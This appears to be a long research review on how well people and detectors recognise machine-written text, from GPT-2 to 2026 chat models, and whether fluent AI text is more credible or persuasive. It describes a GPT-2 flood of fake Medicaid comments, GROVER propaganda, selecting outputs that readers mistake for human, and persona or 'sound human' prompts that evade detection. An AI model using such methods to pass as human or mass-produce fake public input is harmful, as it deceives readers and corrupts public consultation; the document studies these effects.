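The outputs of a template resemble one another, a weakness that GPT-2 lacks. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, exploited this difference in October 2019. Idaho had asked the US government for permission to change its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and a federal website was collecting comments. Weiss trained GPT-2 further on comments from earlier Medicaid consultations, then used a program to submit 1,001 comments that the model had generated. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the site received. Weiss then told the agency, which removed them.

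Weiss also asked people to sort a sample of the comments into human and machine, and they did about as well as guessing. As with net neutrality, the comments were short and the genre was familiar. But each comment had its own wording and argument, so an analyst looking for a shared template would not have found one. This improvement from a better model would not show up in any test where readers judge one text at a time.

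*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether machine-written articles seem reliable, which is a separate question from whether they pass as human. Its model, GROVER, has the same design and size as GPT-2 but was trained only on news (120 gigabytes). Given a headline, a website, a date and an author, it writes a matching article. The researchers compared 100 articles of each of four kinds: human-written news from outlets such as Reuters and the *Guardian*, human-written propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News, and GROVER's versions of both. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each article from 1 to 3 on its style, whether its content made sense, and whether it seemed to come from a trustworthy source.

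Although GROVER's news scored lower than human news, its propaganda scored higher than human propaganda, averaging 2.42 for trustworthiness against 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 3. The difference in propaganda scores is statistically significant but small.

The result also depends heavily on the human-written articles GROVER was compared with. Sites like Natural News often write in an excited, accusing style, and a model trained on thousands of ordinary news sites will tend to tone that down. In one pair of articles against adding fluoride to drinking water, the human writer asked how fluoride "could possibly be anything but harmful," and the article scored 1.7. GROVER's version, in the style of the *Huffington Post*, opened like a health report and scored 2.7, although it contradicted itself about whether fluoride prevents tooth decay. GROVER had also rewritten the headlines, so the ratings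 do not isolate the effect of the article text. Because raters were asked how an article reads, a high score does not mean that anyone believed its claims.

### Why the results do not form one curve

Comparing these scores by date can't show how detection fell as models improved. One reason is that the share of machine text differed between studies, so a reader who always gave the more common answer would score higher in some studies than in others.

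| Study | Generator and text | Readers | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | RNN, restaurant reviews | Paid workers | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | GPT-2 and Heliograf, news | Students, unaided | 54.2% | 60% |
| Ippolito and colleagues | GPT-2, web text, 192 tokens | Paid workers | about 50% | 50% |
| Ippolito and colleagues | GPT-2, web text, 192 tokens | Briefed students | 71.4% | 50% |
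| Maronikolakis and colleagues | GPT-2, seven-word headlines | Students and staff | 50.4% | 68% |

The 86.6% for Yao and colleagues follows from their detection rates if every unmarked review counts as a vote for "human". Their readers missed five out of six fakes, even though this figure would make them seem the best of all.

A fairer measure averages the share of machine texts readers correctly identified and the share of human texts they correctly accepted as human, so guessing always gives 50%. On that measure, readers scored about 56% on the RNN's reviews and about 52% on GPT-2's headlines. Even this small difference is only weak evidence about the models, because the reviews were longer than the headlines and readers had 20 reviews to compare at once.

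Readers' prior knowledge affected their accuracy at least as much as the model did. On the same GPT-2 passages, one group was about 50% accurate and another 71%, a larger difference than any in the table that a better generator might explain. All of these readers knew that some of the texts were fake, unlike the people who met Mark V. Shaney on Usenet or the conference organisers who received papers from SCIgen. People who are not looking for machine text will probably catch less of it than volunteers in an experiment.

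Researchers also differed in how much they corrected or selected the generated text. Yao and colleagues corrected the food words, and the later review generator discarded texts with the wrong sentiment. Gehrmann and colleagues drew at random from samples that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's most famous GPT-2 story, about unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries. Selection can greatly change a result. If readers would spot 70% of a model's raw outputs, an operator who can recognise the ones that would pass has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one in ten tries.

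An experiment could show whether detection falls smoothly or suddenly only if it gave similar readers the same kind of text from a series of weaker and stronger models. None of these studies did. Yao and colleagues varied only the temperature, Ippolito and colleagues varied the length and sampling method, and Zellers and colleagues showed people text from only the largest GROVER model. Kreps and colleagues came closest in the GPT-2 period. They used several sizes of the model in a set of surveys, but they asked readers how credible they found the articles.

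## What readers can tell from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

In 2020 OpenAI ran the kind of experiment that was missing from the GPT-2 period. It asked similar groups of readers to judge news articles from each of eight versions of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight are base models with the same design and training data, so they differ in little besides size.

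### The GPT-3 experiment

The researchers took 25 articles from the news site newser.com, averaging 215 words, and had each model write a version from the title and subtitle. News made up a smaller share of GPT-3's training data than of earlier models', and GPT-3 often continued the opening of a news story as if it were a tweet with replies. To prevent this, the researchers put three earlier news articles before each title. A program selected and formatted the output, so nobody picked the best articles by hand.

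About 80 people in the United States judged each model. Under each title they saw either the real article or the model's version, and chose one of five answers ranging from very likely human to very likely machine, with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know". To check that readers were paying attention, the researchers also tested a deliberately bad control model, which wrote without context and with extra randomness.

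| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (160 million) | 86% | 83–90% | 2.2 |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 1.4 |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 0.56 |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 0.94 |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 0.61 |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 0.61 |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 0.25 |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 0.10 |

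Readers spent more time on each article as the models grew, so a lack of effort does not explain the falling scores.

The largest model's articles varied widely in how many readers they fooled. The one that fooled the most people reported a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of the readers who chose a side thought a machine had written it. It mistakenly described a 1968 split that created the Evangelical United Brethren Church, which actually merged with the Methodists that year. The easiest article to spot was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, and 39% of readers thought a person had written it even though it contained the sentence "You can change your mind" three times in a row.

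### From accuracy to sensitivity

The last column of the table converts accuracy to d′ ("d prime"), a measure of how well people can tell human and machine texts apart. Suppose a reader's impressions of how machine-like the texts seem form two overlapping bell curves, one for human texts and one for machine texts, with a higher average for the machine texts. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A reader who cannot tell the texts apart has a d′ of 0.

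To calculate it, take the share of machine texts that the reader calls machine-written (the hit rate) and the share of human texts that the reader wrongly calls machine-written (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reader with no bias towards either answer is equally accurate on both kinds of text, and the formula becomes

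d′ = 2 × z(accuracy)

For example, z(76%) is about 0.71, so readers of the smallest GPT-3 had a d′ of about 1.4.

The sensitivity measure d′ separates how well readers can tell machine-written text from human text from how readily they call a text machine-written. Yao and colleagues' readers flagged 16.2% of the RNN's restaurant reviews and about 3.4% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.84. An unbiased reader with the same average accuracy, 56%, would have a d′ of only 0.32. On Maronikolakis and colleagues' GPT-2 headlines, average accuracy was 52% and d′ was 0.09. Accuracy was therefore almost equal in the two studies, but d′ was about nine times higher in the first.

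The same correction might apply to the GPT-3 experiment. If its readers leaned towards "human", the values in the table are somewhat too low.

### A smooth decline, a step or noise

Readers' accuracy fell by 24 points from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, but it was seven points higher on the 760-million-parameter model than on the one half its size. A larger model with the same training data should not write worse, so much of that reversal is probably noise. The confidence intervals reflect differences between readers but not chance variation in the 25 articles each model wrote.

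With model size on a logarithmic scale, the best-fitting straight line through the eight scores falls two points per doubling in size, from about 71% for the smallest model to 50% for the largest. It misses the scores of the two smallest models by five to seven points in opposite directions, and the others by less than three. The scores also fit a decline in steps, with the smallest model at 76%, the next five around 63% and the last two around 54%. Eight scores are too few to tell this pattern from an uneven but gradual decline.

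These results count against a single threshold at which machine text becomes convincing. Readers' accuracy was between 60% and 68% for five of the eight models, whereas a single threshold would have split the models into one group that was easy to detect and another close to chance. The same models did improve sharply at arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80%. Over the same increase in size, readers' accuracy fell by only three percentage points.

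The choice of scale also changes how the same scores look on a graph. Readers' accuracy fell 15 points over the first extra 225 million parameters and three points over the last 162 billion, so a linear scale for parameters would show a steep drop followed by a nearly flat line.

Near 50%, accuracy also becomes a poor measure of further progress, so a flat line there does not mean that fluency has stopped improving. Halving d′ from 1.4 to 0.7 lowers accuracy from 76% to 64%, but halving it from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers accuracy only from 52% to 51%. Showing that smaller difference reliably would take nearly 40,000 judgements per model, and OpenAI collected at most about 2,000. With 2,000, an experiment could be expected to detect only differences of more than four points between two models.

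Longer texts should give readers more evidence, as they do for detection software. OpenAI tested this with 12 world news stories from Reuters and GPT-3 versions that averaged 498 words. Readers' accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the control model. But if each sentence adds independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of length, so it would rise only from 0.10 to 0.16, and accuracy only to 53%. The interval around the new result, 48% to 57%, was too wide to show such a change.

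### Training readers on GPT-3

In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues at the University of Washington compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 using stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written the text about 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with GPT-3, so d′ fell from about 0.4 to zero.

The researchers then briefly trained three new groups of readers to spot GPT-3's text, one with detailed instructions, one with annotated examples, and one with pairs of human and machine texts. The best method brought accuracy to 55%, and the gain was not consistent across the three kinds of text. Ippolito and colleagues' students, by contrast, had scored 71% on GPT-2 after a short briefing. GPT-2 made more mistakes, so readers who knew what to look for could find them.

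Dugan and colleagues (2023) used a more realistic task, since people often write the start of a text and let a model continue. Players of their online game read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and tried to say where a machine had taken over from a person. They found the exact boundary about 23% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Some players were much better than others, and those with a good incentive improved with practice.

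These results come from the period of base models, when people tried to spot machine text by looking for mistakes. They already suggested that some readers are better at this than others and that brief training helps little. Both points matter more for chat models.

### Cues that mislead

Readers can also fail to recognise machine-written text when it does contain evidence of its origin. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, which first appeared five months before ChatGPT, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied the short descriptions people write of themselves for job applications, dating sites and holiday lettings. They fine-tuned language models on real profiles and, over six experiments, asked 4,600 people which of 7,600 profiles a machine had written.

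In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. It stayed about the same when people were offered money for correct answers (51.6%) or told after each answer whether they were right (51.2%). People agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they were not guessing at random. They shared ideas about what machine text looks like, and many of those ideas were wrong.

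To find out which, the researchers asked another 1,300 people to mark profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and used software to measure other features.

| Feature of a profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was actually a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | Machine | Person |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Machine | Person |
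| First-person wording or family topics | Person | Neither |

Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be machine-written, but readers were only 8% more likely to judge them so. Profiles with grammatical mistakes were 15% less likely to be machine-written, yet readers were 5% more likely to think they were. A simple rule that labelled a profile machine-written if at least one person had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. This is equivalent to a d′ of 0.44, so readers could have achieved at least that from the text. Readers in the main experiments were right 51.7% of the time, a d′ of only 0.09.

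An operator can exploit those mistakes without a better model. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which profiles people would take for human writing, then used the classifiers to select machine-written profiles. New readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles that people had written. For job profiles, the share was 71%. Readers' overall accuracy in telling the selected profiles from the human-written ones was therefore about 43%, well below chance.

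So 50% is not the limit of how convincing machine text can be, because a model can write text that seems more human than human writing does. Part of that effect comes from subject matter and tone, such as mentioning one's family, which doesn't require a larger model.

### Ordinary readers and chat models

Most of the machine text that people now read comes from chat models such as ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Readers without special experience still find this text hard to recognise. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between their ratings of human text and of text from six language models. The result held even for models with 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's readers had scored 60% at detecting text from a GPT-3 model of about that size. The studies differ too much for an exact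 comparison, but training methods improved greatly between them, and parameter count is a poor guide to fluency across generations of models.

Each person made about two judgements, so the study could have missed a small ability. People who said they had expertise judged more accurately (correlation 0.35), while political orientation made no clear difference.

In a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, researchers showed 1,122 people real and machine-written posts about the 2024 US presidential debate. Its authors include Tiago Ventura, Lisa Singh and Sejin Paik, according to Georgetown University's *McCourt Faculty Find People Struggle to Tell AI From Human Political Posts* (2026). Participants identified the machine-written posts in 58.6% of comparisons, according to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por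 IA* (2026). They did better with posts from TikTok than with posts from X, and they tended to attribute negative posts to people and positive ones to machines.

Comparing two texts is easier than judging one alone, because the reader can use the difference between them. The formula for a choice between two texts is

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

If the participants chose between a human post and a machine one, their 58.6% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. This is low, but higher than the 0.1 that OpenAI's readers scored on the largest GPT-3.

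Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that the researchers had assumed people wrote the real posts. They had screened out automated accounts with Botometer, a tool he considers unreliable, and a real person may also use a chatbot to write a post. Machine-written posts among the supposedly human ones would lower the measured accuracy, because a comparison between two machine texts has no right answer. The effect is probably small. If a machine wrote one in ten of the supposedly human posts, accuracy on the comparisons that did include a human-written post would be about 59.6%.

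In some studies, readers scored close to chance but still had a fair ability to tell human and AI text apart. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 67.3% of human posts and only 43.0% of posts that a model had rewritten, but those figures count "don't know" as a wrong answer. When readers did choose, they called the rewritten posts AI half the time (276 against 275) and the human posts AI only a quarter of the time (48 against 144). That is a d′ of about 0.7, close to what OpenAI's readers managed on mid-sized versions of GPT-3. Like the readers of restaurant reviews in 2017, they noticed some difference but tended to answer "human".

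Readers recognised the more capable model more often. They spotted 48.9% of the posts rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large Anthropic model, and 37.2% of those rewritten by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that can run on a laptop. The small model was probably not the better writer, since its posts were rated less trustworthy. Asking the models to avoid sounding like AI made little difference, and readers still spotted 44.6% of those posts.

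People can use surface cues correctly in some settings. *A moral Turing test* found that readers had a weak ability to recognise machine-written justifications of moral judgements, and that length, typing errors and first-person wording affected how often they succeeded. Chat models seldom make typing errors, so a reader who takes them as a sign of a human writer will usually be right. The profile readers, however, had taken bad grammar as a sign of machine writing.

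In other settings, people miss a machine's style. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* used a GPT model to imitate the answers of panellists on *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme. The imitations had a distinctive style, with a varied vocabulary and few expressions of doubt such as "I think". Participants did not notice this, and rated the imitations as slightly more authentic than the panellists' real answers. Speech in a live debate is often messy and evasive, which gave the model an advantage it would lack against edited articles.

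### Readers who know the style

People who work with chat models every day are better at recognizing machine-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether a person or a model had written English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and for each of these a model had written another article with the same title and subtitle. The freelancers had to explain every answer in a paragraph, which made it hard to click through without reading.

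In the first test, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, wrote the machine articles. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, correctly flagged 56.7% of its articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their d′ was around 0.1, the same as that of OpenAI's readers judging GPT-3's text. Their confidence was high, averaging 4.03 out of 5.

Five people who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, a d′ of more than 3. In 2020, OpenAI's ordinary readers had a d′ of 2.2 on the deliberately bad control model. The experienced readers were therefore better at spotting GPT-4o's polished articles than ordinary readers had been at spotting near-nonsense.

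The researchers then gave the experienced readers harder tests. The table shows the share of machine articles that each one caught.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
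| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles and never flagged a human-written one. Several detection programs did far worse. Binoculars, the detector that needs no training examples, caught at least 80% of the plain GPT-4o and Claude articles but at most 7% of those o1-pro wrote when instructed to sound human.

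Individual readers were less dependable, and knowing one model's habits can mislead a reader about the next model. Reader 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude test as AI-generated. Reader 3 took informal writing as a sign of a human author and missed nearly all of the articles by o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before answering.

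Five readers are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues did not choose them at random. They first tested five freelancers and found one who was nearly perfect, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well on the same articles, which is good evidence that experience predicts skill. These results do not show how common such readers are, or whether they learned the skill by using chat models. People who edit text for a living may already have been good at recognizing machine-generated text.

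In a 2025 study of the upper limit of human detection, Yuxia Wang and colleagues also found high accuracy outside English. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, 19 annotators were right 87.6% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3 for an unbiased reader. They found human writing more concrete, more varied and closer to the local culture. When the researchers described these differences in a model's prompt, its text came closer to human writing in more than half of cases.

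### From mistakes to habits

Readers can recognize machine text by the model's mistakes or by its habits. Anyone who knows the language can notice mistakes such as a contradiction or a sentence that repeats itself, but these have become rarer as models have improved. A habit is a choice that is fine in itself but a model makes much more often than people do. To notice it, a reader has to know how often models and people each make that choice.

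The explanations that Russell and colleagues collected fit this account. Experienced readers looked for words that chat models overuse, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings, and articles that used "notes" and "explains" where a journalist would repeat "says". Inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They expected people to write more grammatically than these models, although people make more grammatical mistakes.

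These habits come largely from the further training that chat models receive. A chat model keeps using the kinds of answer that this training rewarded, even across subjects where different human writers would make different choices. Base GPT-3 had no such training, so once its mistakes became rare, readers had little else to learn to look for. This may be why quick training in spotting machine text helped Elizabeth Clark's readers so little.

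A single overused word can be strong evidence that a machine wrote a text. Suppose a model uses a certain word once in every 500 words, and people use it once in every 10,000. In articles of 700 words, it would appear at least once in about 75% of the model's articles and 7% of the human ones. A reader who knew this and flagged every article containing the word would have a d′ of about 2.2. A reader who didn't know it would see nothing wrong with any of the articles. In posts of 40 words, the word would appear in only about 8% of the model's posts and 0.4% of the human ones, so even a reader who knew to look for it would miss most of the model's posts.

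As models improve, their text gets harder to detect for readers who look only for mistakes. Readers who know the models' stylistic habits can detect text more easily when a model's style is more distinctive, and a more capable model can have a more distinctive style than a weaker one.

### Changing the style in conversation

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's 2025 Turing tests show how much style matters when the model stays the same. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers ran the test with students and with paid online participants. They told some models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

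The test included ELIZA, a 1960s program, as a baseline. ELIZA has no language model and works mostly by turning the user's words into questions. If judges could not identify even ELIZA as a machine, the test would reveal little about the newer systems. The d′ values below measure how well the judges told humans from machines, and a negative value means they usually picked the machine as the human.

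| System | How often judges picked it as the human | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 1.1 |

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its success rate from 36% to 73%, though its underlying ability to write was the same. GPT-4o is far more fluent than ELIZA but did no better, probably because its helpful, well-organised replies matched what judges expected from a chatbot and ELIZA's short, unhelpful ones did not.

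Judges still identified ELIZA as a machine 77% of the time, so the test could expose a weak chatbot. But five minutes of casual chat favours a persona that can give short answers and admit ignorance. The result does not apply to a long article, where every paragraph gives a reader another chance to notice the model's habits.

### Language models as detectors

By late 2026 a reader without experience could ask a chat model instead. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. The models had no web access and no sample texts for comparison. On about 36,000 documents, including news, essays, fiction and peer reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the entirely machine-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one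 of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works at the company that makes Pangram.

This ability developed quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time in 2024, GPT-5.2 75% in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 94% in 2026. Across 61 models, accuracy on the whole task, which also asked who had come up with the ideas, correlated at 0.94 with general capability. Mireshghallah and colleagues had found that smaller models made better detectors, but they used the models only to calculate how probable a text was. Desai and colleagues had the models read the text and give reasons, which included many of the habits that earlier studies of AI writing had described.

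The models could also tell some companies' styles apart. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, no model was right more than 35% of the time. Opus 5.5 and the other models usually mistook text from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude's, perhaps because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output.

The test documents averaged 751 words, so these results do not apply to short posts. Familiarity with the test material probably does not explain the high scores, since accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 newer stories than on the older fiction. The models had more trouble with text that a person had planned or drafted and a model had then written up or polished. Fable 5.2 identified the machine's part in 81% of these mixed texts, compared with 97% of texts that were entirely machine-written. The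 lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words.

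## Whether more fluent text is believed more

A reader may mistake a machine-written article for a person's work and still think it is false. Better writing will mislead more people only if it makes them more likely to believe what the text claims, and psychologists have found one reason why it might.

### Why easy reading could help

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. Repetition has a similar effect, probably because a familiar sentence is easier to take in. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that repeating a statement raised its judged truth by roughly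 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be 0.6 to 0.75 of a point.

Processing fluency is how easy a text is to read. It differs from the fluency of a language model's writing, but the two overlap most when the writing is bad. Garbled sentences are hard to read, so a model that gets the grammar right makes reading easier. But two competent paragraphs may be equally easy to read even if a much better model wrote one of them. If better text convinced people only because it is easier to read, improvements would matter a lot for weak models and hardly at all for strong ones.

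### Credibility across three sizes of GPT-2

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) describes three survey experiments from 2019 on how Americans reacted to news stories written by GPT-2. They compared the versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, researchers gave each model the opening one or two sentences of a *New York Times* article in which a North Korean ambassador protested against the American seizure of a cargo ship. Each model wrote about 20 continuations, and the researchers picked the best three or four. About 500 people took part for each model. About 66% of readers called the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. About 75% said the same of the two larger models' stories, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. One story by the 774-million-parameter model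 scored higher than the real article.

The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives examples of errors that were meant to rule a story out, but two of these errors appear in the stories that the researchers showed to readers. One story described a congressman as the head of a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee". Another gave DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. A third story by the same model connected preparations for a nuclear test with "legitimate game-show celebrations". Two-thirds of readers found stories like these credible.

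Every story began with at least one real sentence from the *New York Times*, which may have made it more believable. Picking the best stories by hand also hides differences between models. If someone always chooses the best of 20, a model that writes well one time in five can look nearly as good as one that writes well half the time. With only three or four stories per model, part of the nine-point difference could come from the particular stories rather than the models.

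Another experiment used stories that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of the same article. A short program deleted advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the three ratings into an index from 1 to 10. The last column of the table converts the index back to an average rating per question, where 3 means "somewhat" (somewhat believable, for example).

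| GPT-2 size (parameters) | Credibility index | Average rating per question |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The smallest of the three models scored significantly lower on credibility than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Solaiman and colleagues took this as a sign of diminishing returns to larger models. OpenAI cited the credibility scores in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, when it published the largest model.

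Three averages with 200 readers each are not enough to show that the gains were shrinking. The statistics in the appendix imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so each difference between two models has a margin of error of about 0.4. The first gain, measured at 0.65, could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.05, and the second, measured at 0.19, anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, and a steady gain of 0.4 per doubling would fit these results about as well as shrinking gains would.

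The appendix also compares the full spread of scores, and the order is the same. But its figure for the gap between the two smaller models implies that, at some score, the share of readers at or below it was 61 percentage points higher for the smallest model. That is hard to reconcile with averages only 0.65 apart, so the averages are safer to rely on.

Solaiman and colleagues add that the largest model's advantage came mainly from its best stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model, but a gap of five readers is too small to establish a difference.

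### Readers who excuse mistakes

The written comments help explain why the scores were so close. Readers' accuracy ratings varied more between the models than their believability and clarity ratings, and believability mattered more to their overall judgement. Readers who noticed a mistake or a lack of sources often still rated a story as credible because its events seemed plausible.

One reader of the smallest model's text wrote, "Sounds like something Trump would let happen." Another trusted a story because it quoted officials from several countries. A third rejected a story because it said the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars. Several people suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

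Getting more details right therefore made a model's stories only slightly more credible. Many readers will accept the rest of a story if it quotes a few officials and fits what they expect of North Korea and the president. Even the 355-million-parameter model could often write such a story.

A story can also seem credible without changing anyone's mind. Kreps and colleagues tested this with 1,506 people and nine texts about a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. Three were real articles from the *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press and Fox News. The largest GPT-2 model produced three more by continuing the first sentence of each article. The last three were the same GPT-2 stories with a warning that they might contain false or AI-generated content. Two people had ranked 20 outputs to find the best ones, but the Associated Press continuation still changed subject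 to a meeting held by the president of Ukraine.

Readers' politics affected how credible they found a story, but the stories did little to change their policy views. Republicans strongly supported a border wall and Democrats strongly opposed it, whichever text they had read. The warning did not change those views either, even among people who found the stories less credible because of it. Most Americans already had a firm opinion on the wall, and one news story gave them little reason to revise it. A story's credibility rating is therefore a poor measure of how much it persuades readers.

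### Persuasion across 24 models

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested persuasion directly by comparing the opinions of people who had read a message with those of people who had not. It covered 24 models, of which 22 were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained the base version of each open model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that differences in later training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models of the time whose sizes have not been disclosed.

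Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten US policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults rated their support for one of these positions from 0 to 100. About 75% first read a machine-written message, 5% read one by a person, and 20% read nothing.

A message from a model of average size moved its readers 5.77 points towards its position. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

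persuasive effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × 0.69), and making it ten times larger adds 2.9. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, which takes ten times as many extra parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues call this sharply diminishing returns. Curves did not fit their data significantly better than a straight line, so persuasion shows no clear threshold when plotted against the logarithm of model size.

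The straight line may still exaggerate how much persuasiveness the largest models gain from their size. It rises by 4.7 points between 7 billion parameters and 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the two commercial models. Yet neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages either. However, each of the smaller models had only about 350 readers, so one model's good result may be partly luck.

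Persuasiveness also depended on the subject. Messages in favour of privatising more of veterans' healthcare changed people's views much more than messages about affirmative action, which had little effect. Larger models had a greater advantage over smaller ones on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action, where the advantage was small.

### Task completion and the case for a threshold

Hackenburg and colleagues then investigated why larger models persuaded more. They gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the side requested, and called the total its task completion score. The standard was low, since a message had to meet each criterion only "for the most part". GPT-4 did most of the scoring, after its scores matched the researchers' 96% of the time on a sample of 200 messages.

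The researchers tested whether a model's persuasiveness could be predicted by its task completion score or by its messages' length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and use of moral and emotional language. Only task completion was a reliable predictor. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 were estimated to persuade nobody, while between 2.5 and 3 persuasiveness rose steeply with the score. When the researchers controlled for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect task completion scores, so larger models could not score higher.

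A flat line followed by a steep rise looks like a threshold, but the scoring method could produce the same shape without any abrupt change. Suppose a message moves readers by 8 points if it meets all three criteria and by nothing if it misses one. Suppose also that every failed message meets two of the three. These invented figures give the following results for four models:

| Messages that meet all three criteria | Average score | Average effect |
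|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 points |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 points |
| 75% | 2.75 | 6 points |
| 100% | 3.0 | 8 points |

The persuasive effect rises in exact proportion to the share of complete messages. Plotted against the average score, it stays at zero up to a score of 2 and then climbs, because a message earns two points for being legible and on topic even if it argues for the wrong side and persuades nobody. On this account, the threshold is whether a single message makes its case, so a model's average persuasiveness rises without a jump as it writes more complete messages.

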